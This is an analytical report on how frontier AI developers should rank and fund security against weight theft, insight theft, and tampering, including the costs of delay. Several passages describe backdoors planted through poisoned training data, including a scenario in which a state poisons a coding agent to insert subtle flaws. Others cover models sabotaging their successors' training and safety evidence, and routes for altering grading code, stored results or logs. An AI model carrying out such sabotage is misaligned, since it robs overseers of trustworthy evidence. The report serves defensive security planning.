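Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a company could secure its weights and still lose most of its lead, though they do not dispute the case for protecting weights. Each year, better algorithms have had about the same effect as tripling computing power, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together these amount to roughly a fifteenfold annual increase in effective computing power. A country short of chips could make up part of the difference by stealing methods.

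Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a company may need to protect many people, documents and conversations as well as its few most valuable assets, because even the most important insights can leak in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of insights with DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The example is weaker than it first appears, because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention both figures and do not present the case as an example of theft. It suggests that good methods are very valuable to a company that already has many chips.

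Many thieves would lack such resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the thief could sell a training recipe to someone who has them, or use it to fix one weakness. Some insights also take few resources to apply. A small team might use a stolen technique for fine-tuning, or for connecting a model to tools, to make a publicly available model more capable. The reply is convincing for techniques like these and less so for methods that help only in a very large training run.

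It is also uncertain whether the spread of an insight would be harmful overall. The developer would usually lose money, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the effect on society highly contested. They therefore conclude only that if a company decides an insight is sensitive, protecting the weights will not keep the insight secret.

### Integrity first

Banerjee and Aarne argue from the neglect of integrity, for which no framework like RAND's sets out the threats or defines levels of protection.

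They concede that companies also have a reputation to lose if someone tampers with their models, so it is not obvious why the market would protect availability better. One likely explanation is that customers notice an outage within minutes and complain, but may never learn that a model has a backdoor. The company then has little commercial reason to look for one until somebody else finds it.

Extra work on a neglected problem might be useful, but the problem can still be a small one. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering could do great harm because so many people would depend on a single model. They imagine that by late 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies, and that Chinese intelligence poisons one of the main coding agents. The agent adds subtle flaws whenever it recognises American software. One corrupted model thus weakens thousands of systems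 that spies previously had to break into separately. When the developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so the government and companies have to rewrite years of work.

The scenario is invented, and for the attack to succeed, the poisoned data has to get through the filters, the trigger has to work reliably, and the flaws have to go unnoticed for most of a year. Banerjee and Aarne support the premise of growing dependence on AI with US government figures. For example, the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Greater dependence means more would be at stake in a successful attack, but it doesn't make success more likely.

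Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely for now to sabotage a rival's models by making them worse, since AI is not yet central to making weapons and they see no urgent race between the United States and China. They expect this to change, and cite past sabotage of nuclear programmes and industrial control systems as evidence that states attack technologies they consider strategic. Their assessment covers only sabotage, and a state could already have reasons to want a model that serves its interests.

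In their own scenario, the spies have to steal employees' credentials and study the data filters before they know what poisoned data to plant. Better confidentiality would have made the tampering harder, so a developer that ranks integrity first still has to keep some things secret, beginning with how its filters work.

Their definition of AI integrity covers weights, training data, and the infrastructure for training and running models, but does not mention evaluation systems. A model could fully meet the definition and still reach the public because someone had altered its test results.

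### Safety cases and the evidence behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power. AI developers' policies now take a similar form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what a developer should make "a strong argument" for at each level of capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff collect the possible routes to severe harm, the safeguard for each, and tests of how well it works. An internal advisory group reviews this material before recommending whether to deploy a model.

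OpenAI lists five claims that could help show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Each depends on evidence from systems that someone could tamper with:

| Claim | Examples of evidence | Systems the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Tests of how well it acts autonomously | Test tasks, grading code and results |
| It applies human values in new situations | Attempts by testers to provoke harmful actions; reports from users | Test environments and transcripts |
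| It follows instructions | Large-scale use, or tests in realistic settings | Records of use and of tests |
| Oversight detects and stops harmful actions | Trials with an agent trained to misbehave | Monitors and logs |
| The system gives it no means of doing harm | Tests in which the model tries to bypass weaker versions of the controls | Sandboxes and permissions |

Theft of the model's weights does the most damage to the argument about misuse, unlike the argument about misalignment, which is most vulnerable to false evidence. OpenAI could argue that malicious users cannot get the model to help with a harmful task, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these claims holds for someone who has stolen the weights and runs the model privately.

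Anthropic comes closer to arguing for protecting evidence first. In its policy, it warns that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. When models can automate AI research, they may also produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. At that point, Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It does not say that developers should protect grading code or logs better than weights.

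That conclusion faces two objections. One is that false evidence does harm only if it hides a real danger. If the model is safe, releasing it based on a corrupted test hurts nobody, whereas stolen weights can be misused even if every test was accurate. But a developer runs the tests because it doesn't know whether the model is safe, so it can't decide how well to protect them by assuming that it is.

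The other objection is that a safety case has several lines of evidence, so one false result should conflict with the rest. This holds when the lines are independent, but it is much less reassuring if the same model wrote the test code, summarised the transcripts and monitored internal use, because a single fault could then distort all three in the same way.

### What company policies put first

Company policies first focused on protecting model weights, and most still treat them as the main asset. In December 2025, METR compared the policies of 12 companies and found commitments on the security of weights in all but Naver's. Weight security is the only one of METR's nine elements of comparison that is about keeping an asset secure. METR was looking for what the policies had in common, so some may protect other assets too.

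The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which METR included in its comparison, has commitments on weight security and separate capability thresholds for misalignment. Those thresholds concern what the model itself might do, and they do not replace protecting the model from people who would alter it.

Anthropic has moved further towards covering tampering. The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) was meant to keep people from illicitly obtaining weights. By October 2026, Anthropic defined the aim of security in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. In the current version of its scaling policy, dated July 2026, the list of threats grows as models become more capable:

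| What the model can do, or how people use it | Main security threats a developer should address |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Theft or modification of models, even by well-resourced groups |
| Work with extensive access in settings where people rely on it heavily | Sabotage by the model, including of its successors' training and safety evidence |
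| Automate AI research | All of these, along with misuse or modification of models by insiders, up to the chief executive |

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them if its competitors do not. For the second and fourth rows, Anthropic suggests security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Many SL4 measures, such as requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, would also make tampering harder. But RAND designed SL4 to stop theft, so a company could meet it in full and still train on poisoned data.

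OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names weights, training data and customer data as critical assets and commits the company to maintaining their confidentiality, integrity and availability. The measures it lists are narrower. Two of the four groups deal specifically with unreleased weights or access to them, and the other two cover insiders and outside checks on security. OpenAI says the list is incomplete, so it may protect training data in ways it does not describe.

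The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contains more that would help against tampering. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI requires authorisation, testing and records for every change to its systems, and procedures for reversing changes. The framework also lists an uneditable database of agents' actions as a possible safeguard, and says that a model might cause harm because an adversary has subverted it. But it describes the threats for security staff to analyse in terms of access to models and misuse of them, and it does not name grading code or test records as assets.

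This may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, starting with sandboxes during research and close monitoring of models used inside the company. Both measures guard against harm the model could cause before any customer has used it.

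### What laws and proposed laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, so the law covers tampering as well as theft. But this requirement applies only to weights. An attacker could change the results of a safety test without modifying any weights, or influence the weights indirectly by poisoning a web page that ends up in the training data.

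The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of both the Code and the Californian law, which probably helps explain why so many of the listed measures concern unreleased weights.

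Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader American framework under which a "critical safety incident" would include the unauthorised removal or the deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights. This treats theft and tampering alike. But it too defines tampering by what happens to the weights, and it is unclear whether it would cover a company unknowingly training on poisoned data.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to focus on weights. A weight file is a definite object, and a company can usually tell whether someone has copied or changed it. The evidence that a model is safe is spread across test code, transcripts, logs and staff judgements, so a legal duty to protect it would be harder to define and enforce.

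### Detection, reversal, evidence and spread

Asking the same questions about each compromise makes the arguments easier to compare. The answers below are for typical cases and follow from the published work. Adding up the columns would be meaningless because the answers are not scores.

| Compromise | Would the developer notice? | Can it be undone? | Does it falsify evidence? | Does it affect later models? |
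|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Perhaps, because the files are large | No | No | Only models the thief builds from them |
| Theft of an insight | Often not | No | No | Yes, the thief's |
| Sabotage that makes a model worse | Usually, if the effect is large | Yes, by retraining | Usually not, since tests reveal it | Possibly, if they use the same data |
| A backdoor from poisoned data | Probably not, if tests lack the trigger | The model can be replaced, but its past work remains | Yes, tests wrongly suggest it is safe | Possibly, through shared data or training |
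| Replacement of finished weights | Yes, if the company checks them | Yes, by restoring the originals | Yes, until someone notices | Only if training continues from them |
| Altered grading code or results | Only with a separate record | Tests can be repeated, but decisions may be final | Yes | Yes, if the company reuses the code |
| Altered monitors or logs | Only with a separate record | Missing records may be lost for good | Yes | Indirectly, by hiding other tampering |
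| A cluster forced offline | At once | Yes, at a cost | No | It delays them |

Detection depends partly on what a company has chosen to check. Anthropic has built a prototype that tests whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. In *Previous goals*, Anthropic explains that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems, which exposed one extremely rare, harmless error. This is a good sign that the check can catch small faults, but, like a checksum, it would not catch a backdoor learned in training.

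**Reversal** is closely tied to detection. Anthropic's scaling policy says that irreversible sabotage by a model would generally be sabotage that nobody notices, presumably because a company can repair what it finds. This is reasonable for altered code or settings, but not for stolen files, which nobody can recall. How quickly a company notices can also matter as much as whether it notices at all. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the developer eventually finds the backdoor, but by then the corrupted model has written nine months of code.

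Asking whether a compromise can be reversed supports protecting weights first more than it supports the other rankings. OpenAI uses a similar test to decide which dangerous capabilities to track, requiring, among other conditions, that the resulting harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". It applies this test to what its models could do in the world. If OpenAI applied the test to its own assets, stolen weights and insights would rank near the top, along with any false test result that led to an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights.

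The main reason to treat tampering separately from theft is that tampering can falsify the evidence a company needs to detect other compromises. Without reliable logs, for instance, a company may be unable to tell whether anyone copied the weights or changed the training data. Even someone who considers theft of weights the worst outcome therefore has good reason to protect the logs that would reveal it.

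**Spread** matters most for compromises that can reproduce themselves. The clearest example is a misaligned model that helps train its successor, because it could make the successor misaligned, and the successor could do the same to the next model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that companies already use models to write code and intend to automate research with them, which would give a misaligned model many opportunities to influence its successor.

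In response, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. The records could help with all four questions, but only if the models searching them are trustworthy.

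## Dividing a limited security budget

A developer that has decided which compromises would do the most harm still has to decide how much to spend on preventing each one. Economists have a well-known model for how much to spend on protecting a single asset, but it needs adjusting when much of the harm would fall on outsiders or when an attacker can choose between several routes.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

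Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information. Their answer is the amount that gives the largest net benefit:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z

- **z** is the money the company spends on extra security.
- **v** is the asset's vulnerability, the probability that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing extra.
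- **S(z, v)** is the probability that an attack would succeed after the company has spent z.
- **L** is the damage from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.

Without extra security, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v)L. The model assumes that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes a vulnerable asset perfectly safe. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

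Suppose, using invented figures, that spending z on security reduces the probability of a breach from v to S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. The expected loss without that spending, vL, is $50 million, and α is 0.5 for each $1 million spent. The net benefit is largest when (αz + 1)² = αvL, which here is 25. This makes αz + 1 equal to 5, so the best amount to spend is $8 million.

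| Spending on security | Expected loss afterwards | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $2 million | $25 million | $27 million |
| $4 million | $16.7 million | $20.7 million |
| $8 million | $10 million | $18 million |
| $12 million | $7.1 million | $19.1 million |
| $18 million | $5 million | $23 million |

The company does best by accepting an expected loss of $10 million, because removing more of it would cost more than it saved.

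The answer depends heavily on α, which nobody can measure precisely. If security spending were less effective, with α at 0.08, the company should increase its spending to $12.5 million. If α were 0.02 or lower, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar.

The most vulnerable asset is not always the best one to spend on. Gordon and Loeb studied a formula in which very vulnerable assets are extremely expensive to protect. With one set of figures, a company should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. They give the example of a company trying to sell a division when so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. An algorithmic insight that hundreds of researchers discuss every day may be too expensive to protect for the same reason.

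### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb found that, for both of their formulas, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For an expected loss of $50 million, the limit is $18.4 million. The best amount can be well below this limit. With the formula in the example above, it can't exceed 25% of the expected loss, and in that example it was 16%.

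They left open whether the limit applied more widely. Lelarge proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) that it holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. Baryshnikov proved the same result independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

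Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best spend, z. At that point another dollar saves exactly one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the original loss vL must have been at least Re^(z/R). Therefore z/vL is at most (z/R)e^(−z/R), which reaches its maximum of 1/e when z equals R.

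Lelarge also explains when log-convexity is a reasonable assumption. If a company can choose from many independent defences, each of which cuts the risk by some percentage, it will buy the best-value defences first and get less for its money from each later one. If it can also buy part of a defence, the remaining risk is a log-convex function of spending.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. Suppose a company could almost eliminate a threat by spending an amount b, and the risk falls roughly in line with (1 − z/b)^k as spending, z, rises. When k is just above 2, the best spend can be close to half of the expected loss. Willemson then dropped a technical requirement about how smoothly the risk falls, which allowed k to approach 1 and the best spend to approach the whole of the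 expected loss. In that extreme case, the company would save barely more than it spent. Hausken's earlier exceptions departed further from the original model.

Some defences for frontier developers are likely to be exceptions too. A network meant to be isolated gains little protection if one outside connection is forgotten, so most of the benefit comes only when the work is complete. Gordon and Loeb assumed that companies could spend in small steps with no fixed costs, and acknowledged that fixed costs would raise the share worth spending. A finance director who used 37% of the expected loss as a limit might reject such a defence even if it was worth buying.

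The model also does not cover catastrophic losses. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million. They say this is unrealistic for immense losses and that the model is not intended for protecting national assets. Companies that want to avoid such risks should spend more than it recommends. The model might therefore help a developer decide how much to spend on protecting a cluster from ordinary outages, but not on protecting an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

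### Several assets and one budget

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, extends it to companies with many assets. Managers estimate the value and vulnerability of each one, then ask how much the next $1 million would save if they spent it there. Its invented example is a maker of household appliances. Two of the company's databases would each cost it $100 million if breached, but one has an 80% chance of a breach and the other a 20% chance. The guide assumes that early spending has a larger effect on the more vulnerable database, which gives these savings:

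| | Database with an 80% chance of a breach | Database with a 20% chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Second $1 million | $7.0 million | $3.3 million |
| Third $1 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Fourth $1 million | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |

A company with only $3 million for the two databases should spend the first million on the riskier one, the second on the safer one, and the third on the riskier one. A company with a larger budget should still stop at $3 million for the riskier database, because a fourth million would save only $0.6 million. A fourth million for the safer database would just pay for itself. A company can therefore be right to spend less overall on the database with the larger expected loss, even though that database should get the first million.

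A developer could use the same procedure without exact figures by asking what the next few engineers would achieve on each asset. If it already guards its weights well and has barely begun to protect its grading code, the next engineer might do more good working on the grading code, even if the weights are more valuable.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

A company that uses the Gordon-Loeb model in the usual way counts only its own losses. If a thief used stolen weights for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on the victims of those attacks. Economists call such costs externalities, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a version of the model that adds them to the company's losses.

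Suppose that in the $50 million case, outsiders also face an expected loss of $150 million, which security spending reduces at the same rate as the company's. When everyone's losses are counted, the best amount to spend rises from $8 million to $18 million. The extra $10 million would save outsiders $15 million and the company only $5 million, so it would be worthwhile for society but leave the company $5 million worse off.

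Companies do seem to ignore these costs. In a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives and found that they gave little or no consideration to externalities. Case studies of four companies that had suffered major breaches, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, showed that the companies quickly increased their security spending afterward. The breaches often hurt that year's earnings but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price, so investors put little lasting pressure on companies to prevent them.

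Companies can also underinvest because they rely on one another. Lelarge modelled a network in which infections spread between computers, so each owner who pays for protection also makes the others safer. The owners spend too little because they don't receive the full benefit. In some versions of the model, an owner has less reason to invest when more of the others do. Frontier developers are similarly connected through shared suppliers. A developer that paid to secure an open-source library would also protect its rivals, so each might wait for another to pay.

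Governments can change these incentives, but a badly designed rule can reduce security. Gordon and colleagues point out that this happens when a company's security budget is fixed and already well spent, and the rule makes it spend the money differently. Executives in their survey said that cost sharing, grants and tax incentives would do the most to make them spend more. Legal liability could also help by making a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others.

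### When the attacker can choose the route

The Gordon-Loeb model treats the probability of an attack as fixed, but an attacker who finds one route blocked will often try another. After British banks introduced chip cards to secure payments in shops, criminals used cloned cards in foreign cash machines, and fraud increased on purchases made without the physical card.

This is the reasoning behind the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link. When several routes lead to the same goal, the attacker's chance of success is that of the easiest route, so strengthening any other route achieves little. Consider an invented case in which an attacker wants a dangerous model to pass its safety tests. Attempts to edit the grading code would succeed 60% of the time, attempts to alter the stored results 50% of the time, and attempts to swap the model 10% of the time. A wrongly approved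 model would cost $100 million, and $1 million of security halves the chance of success on whichever route the developer protects. If the attacker always takes the best route, these are the results:

| What the developer protects | Attacker's best chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | $60 million |
| The model, for $1 million | 60% | $60 million |
| The grading code, for $1 million | 50% | $50 million |
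| The grading code and the stored results, for $2 million | 30% | $30 million |

Protecting the model achieves nothing here. Protecting the grading code halves the chance that an attack on it succeeds, but the expected loss falls by only $10 million because the attacker alters the stored results instead. A manager who considered the grading code alone would have expected the loss to fall by $30 million.

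This reasoning applies when an attacker can choose between alternative routes, which are the OR nodes of an attack tree. If the attacker has to get through several layers in turn, the developer can strengthen whichever layer is cheapest to improve. The reasoning also assumes that the attacker knows which route is easiest and is willing to use it. A criminal who only knows how to phish employees will not switch to planting a spy, so the developer needs to compare the routes that its likely attackers could use. It can do this in more detail with an attack-defence tree, by calculating the most that each defence budget can make an attacker spend.

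*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) models a defender with several locations who does not know which one the attacker prefers, while the attacker can see how well each is defended. Strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely, and the defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended. A developer could apply this by accepting weak security on systems that hold nothing valuable and can't be used to reach other systems. The evaluation environments that Anthropic overlooked seemed to be low-value systems of this kind, but models used them to reach other companies.

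Checking for such connections by hand takes a long time in a large network. In *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*, Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of defences under a fixed budget. Many organisations rank software flaws by a standard severity score, but a single flaw's score does not show whether an attacker could reach it or how many attack paths use it. Their method generates an attack graph once, then extracts the attacks that would compromise each asset and the defences that would stop them. It then searches for the set of defences, and their placement in the network, that leaves the least risk within the budget. A minor flaw that appears in many attack paths can therefore deserve attention before a severe flaw that does not help an attacker reach any asset.

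The method measures risk by adding up the likelihood and impact of every path. If no one revises the likelihoods when the defences change, blocking a path that no sensible attacker would have taken can lower the total. The company could then repeat the mistake of protecting the wrong path.

### What experts would do first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic published attempt to rank AI security work by value for effort. It ranks projects for the whole field, including governments, so it is not a budget for one company.

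The researchers began with five scoping interviews, after inviting 30 people, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop of 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas, and each of them rated the importance of the resulting projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each of the 68 projects would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The formula for cost-effectiveness was:

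cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

"Effort" includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The formula divides the credit for a project equally among the groups working on it, so a fourth group that joins three others gets a quarter of the credit.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Hub for security guidance and tools |
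| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own infrastructure |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
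| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government-supported background checks |

Only information sharing and the risk management framework for agents appear on both lists. The study's appendix gives a different pair, the framework and the auditing protocols, partly because the researchers merged three similar projects on information sharing and then refilled the lists. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, but do not appear in the printed cost-effectiveness list. By the published scores, they were the only project in the top ten on both measures before the merger.

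The cost-effective list consists mostly of documents and agreements that a small group could produce, while the important list contains more engineering and national policy. The resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness at 2.29 but scored only 8.75 for importance, whereas confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. A developer could complete everything on the cost-effective list and still have its model weights exposed in chip memory. Cost-effectiveness is therefore a good way to decide what to do first, but it does not justify leaving out an expensive measure.

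The formula also suits research funders better than it suits companies protecting themselves. Confidential computing scores lower when more groups are already working on it, but their work helps a developer deciding whether to install it, because it should make the technology cheaper and more reliable.

The exact rankings are fragile. Before averaging, the researchers converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the descriptions they had given participants. If one expert changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by at least 6.4 points. The top three projects are less than one point apart, and the top ten are within 12 points. The researchers acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited through professional networks, and that they could not count confidential projects.

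Some of the study's contributors have a financial interest in the results. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluations and security audits to AI developers. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. The study discloses that its recommendations on red-teaming, auditing, partnerships and standards could expand Irregular's market. Another contributor, Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations about agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The workshop participants, not only the authors, rated importance, which limits the problem. But Irregular staff helped design the method, which is a reason for another group to repeat the exercise, especially for auditing.

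### Rules for what to do when

Other publications give rules for what to do first without calculating scores. The most common rule is to get the fundamentals right before buying exotic defences. This rule agrees with both economic arguments, since the first dollars usually reduce risk the most, and an attacker who can use a leaked password does not need to intercept radio emissions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable to choose different security levels for weights and insights. Doing so saves money if the two assets differ in value or in how likely attackers are to target them. The saving is smaller than it appears when the assets share systems. An engineer's stolen password may give an attacker access to the research code and a route to the weights, so the company has to protect the password to the higher standard.

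The rule for security measures that take a long time to build is to start them early, even if the company might never need them. Thiergart and colleagues follow this rule in their SL5 draft, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

A developer can start slow projects while it works on the fundamentals, because the early stages often cost little. It can tell a chipmaker what security features it wants, or choose a site that would suit a shielded building, while most of its security staff are still fixing access controls. These steps would let it move faster later. The companies studied by Gordon and colleagues waited for a breach and then spent heavily. That is a poor plan for a frontier developer, because it can't recall stolen weights and would need years to build the missing defences.

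### Spending in money and in time

No frontier developer appears to publish how much it spends on security. The closest public figures are partial. For example, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but that forecast doesn't show what developers spend now.

Security spending at ordinary companies is not much help in setting a frontier AI developer's budget. Gordon and colleagues interviewed executives whose companies spent between 3% and 12% of their information technology budgets on security. For a developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing, the same shares would be $300 million to $1.2 billion, but there is no reason to think that security costs rise in proportion to the number of chips. They also recommended that the US financial regulator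 suggest that companies disclose their security spending in dollars. If AI developers did so, outsiders could at least see whether security spending was keeping pace with other spending.

Money may also be less scarce than time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

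A developer that stopped all its research for six weeks would fall behind its rivals by roughly the equivalent of a 13% increase in computing power. This rough calculation uses Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms have had about the same effect each year as tripling computing power. Anthropic should lose less algorithmic progress from its delay because its smaller-scale research continued.

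Permanent restrictions can take more time from research than a single delay. A rule that slowed all research by 12% would lose about six weeks of work every year. A developer could include this in the Gordon-Loeb model by pricing each week of delay and adding the total to z. Two defences with the same purchase price might then rank very differently. For example, an automatic check on the grading code runs while researchers do other work, whereas a ban on working across research compartments slows them every day.

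Competition makes a week's delay more damaging, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to those that do not. If all the leading developers paused for the same six weeks, none would fall behind the others. Each would then have less reason to skip slow security work, though all would still lose six weeks of revenue from better models.
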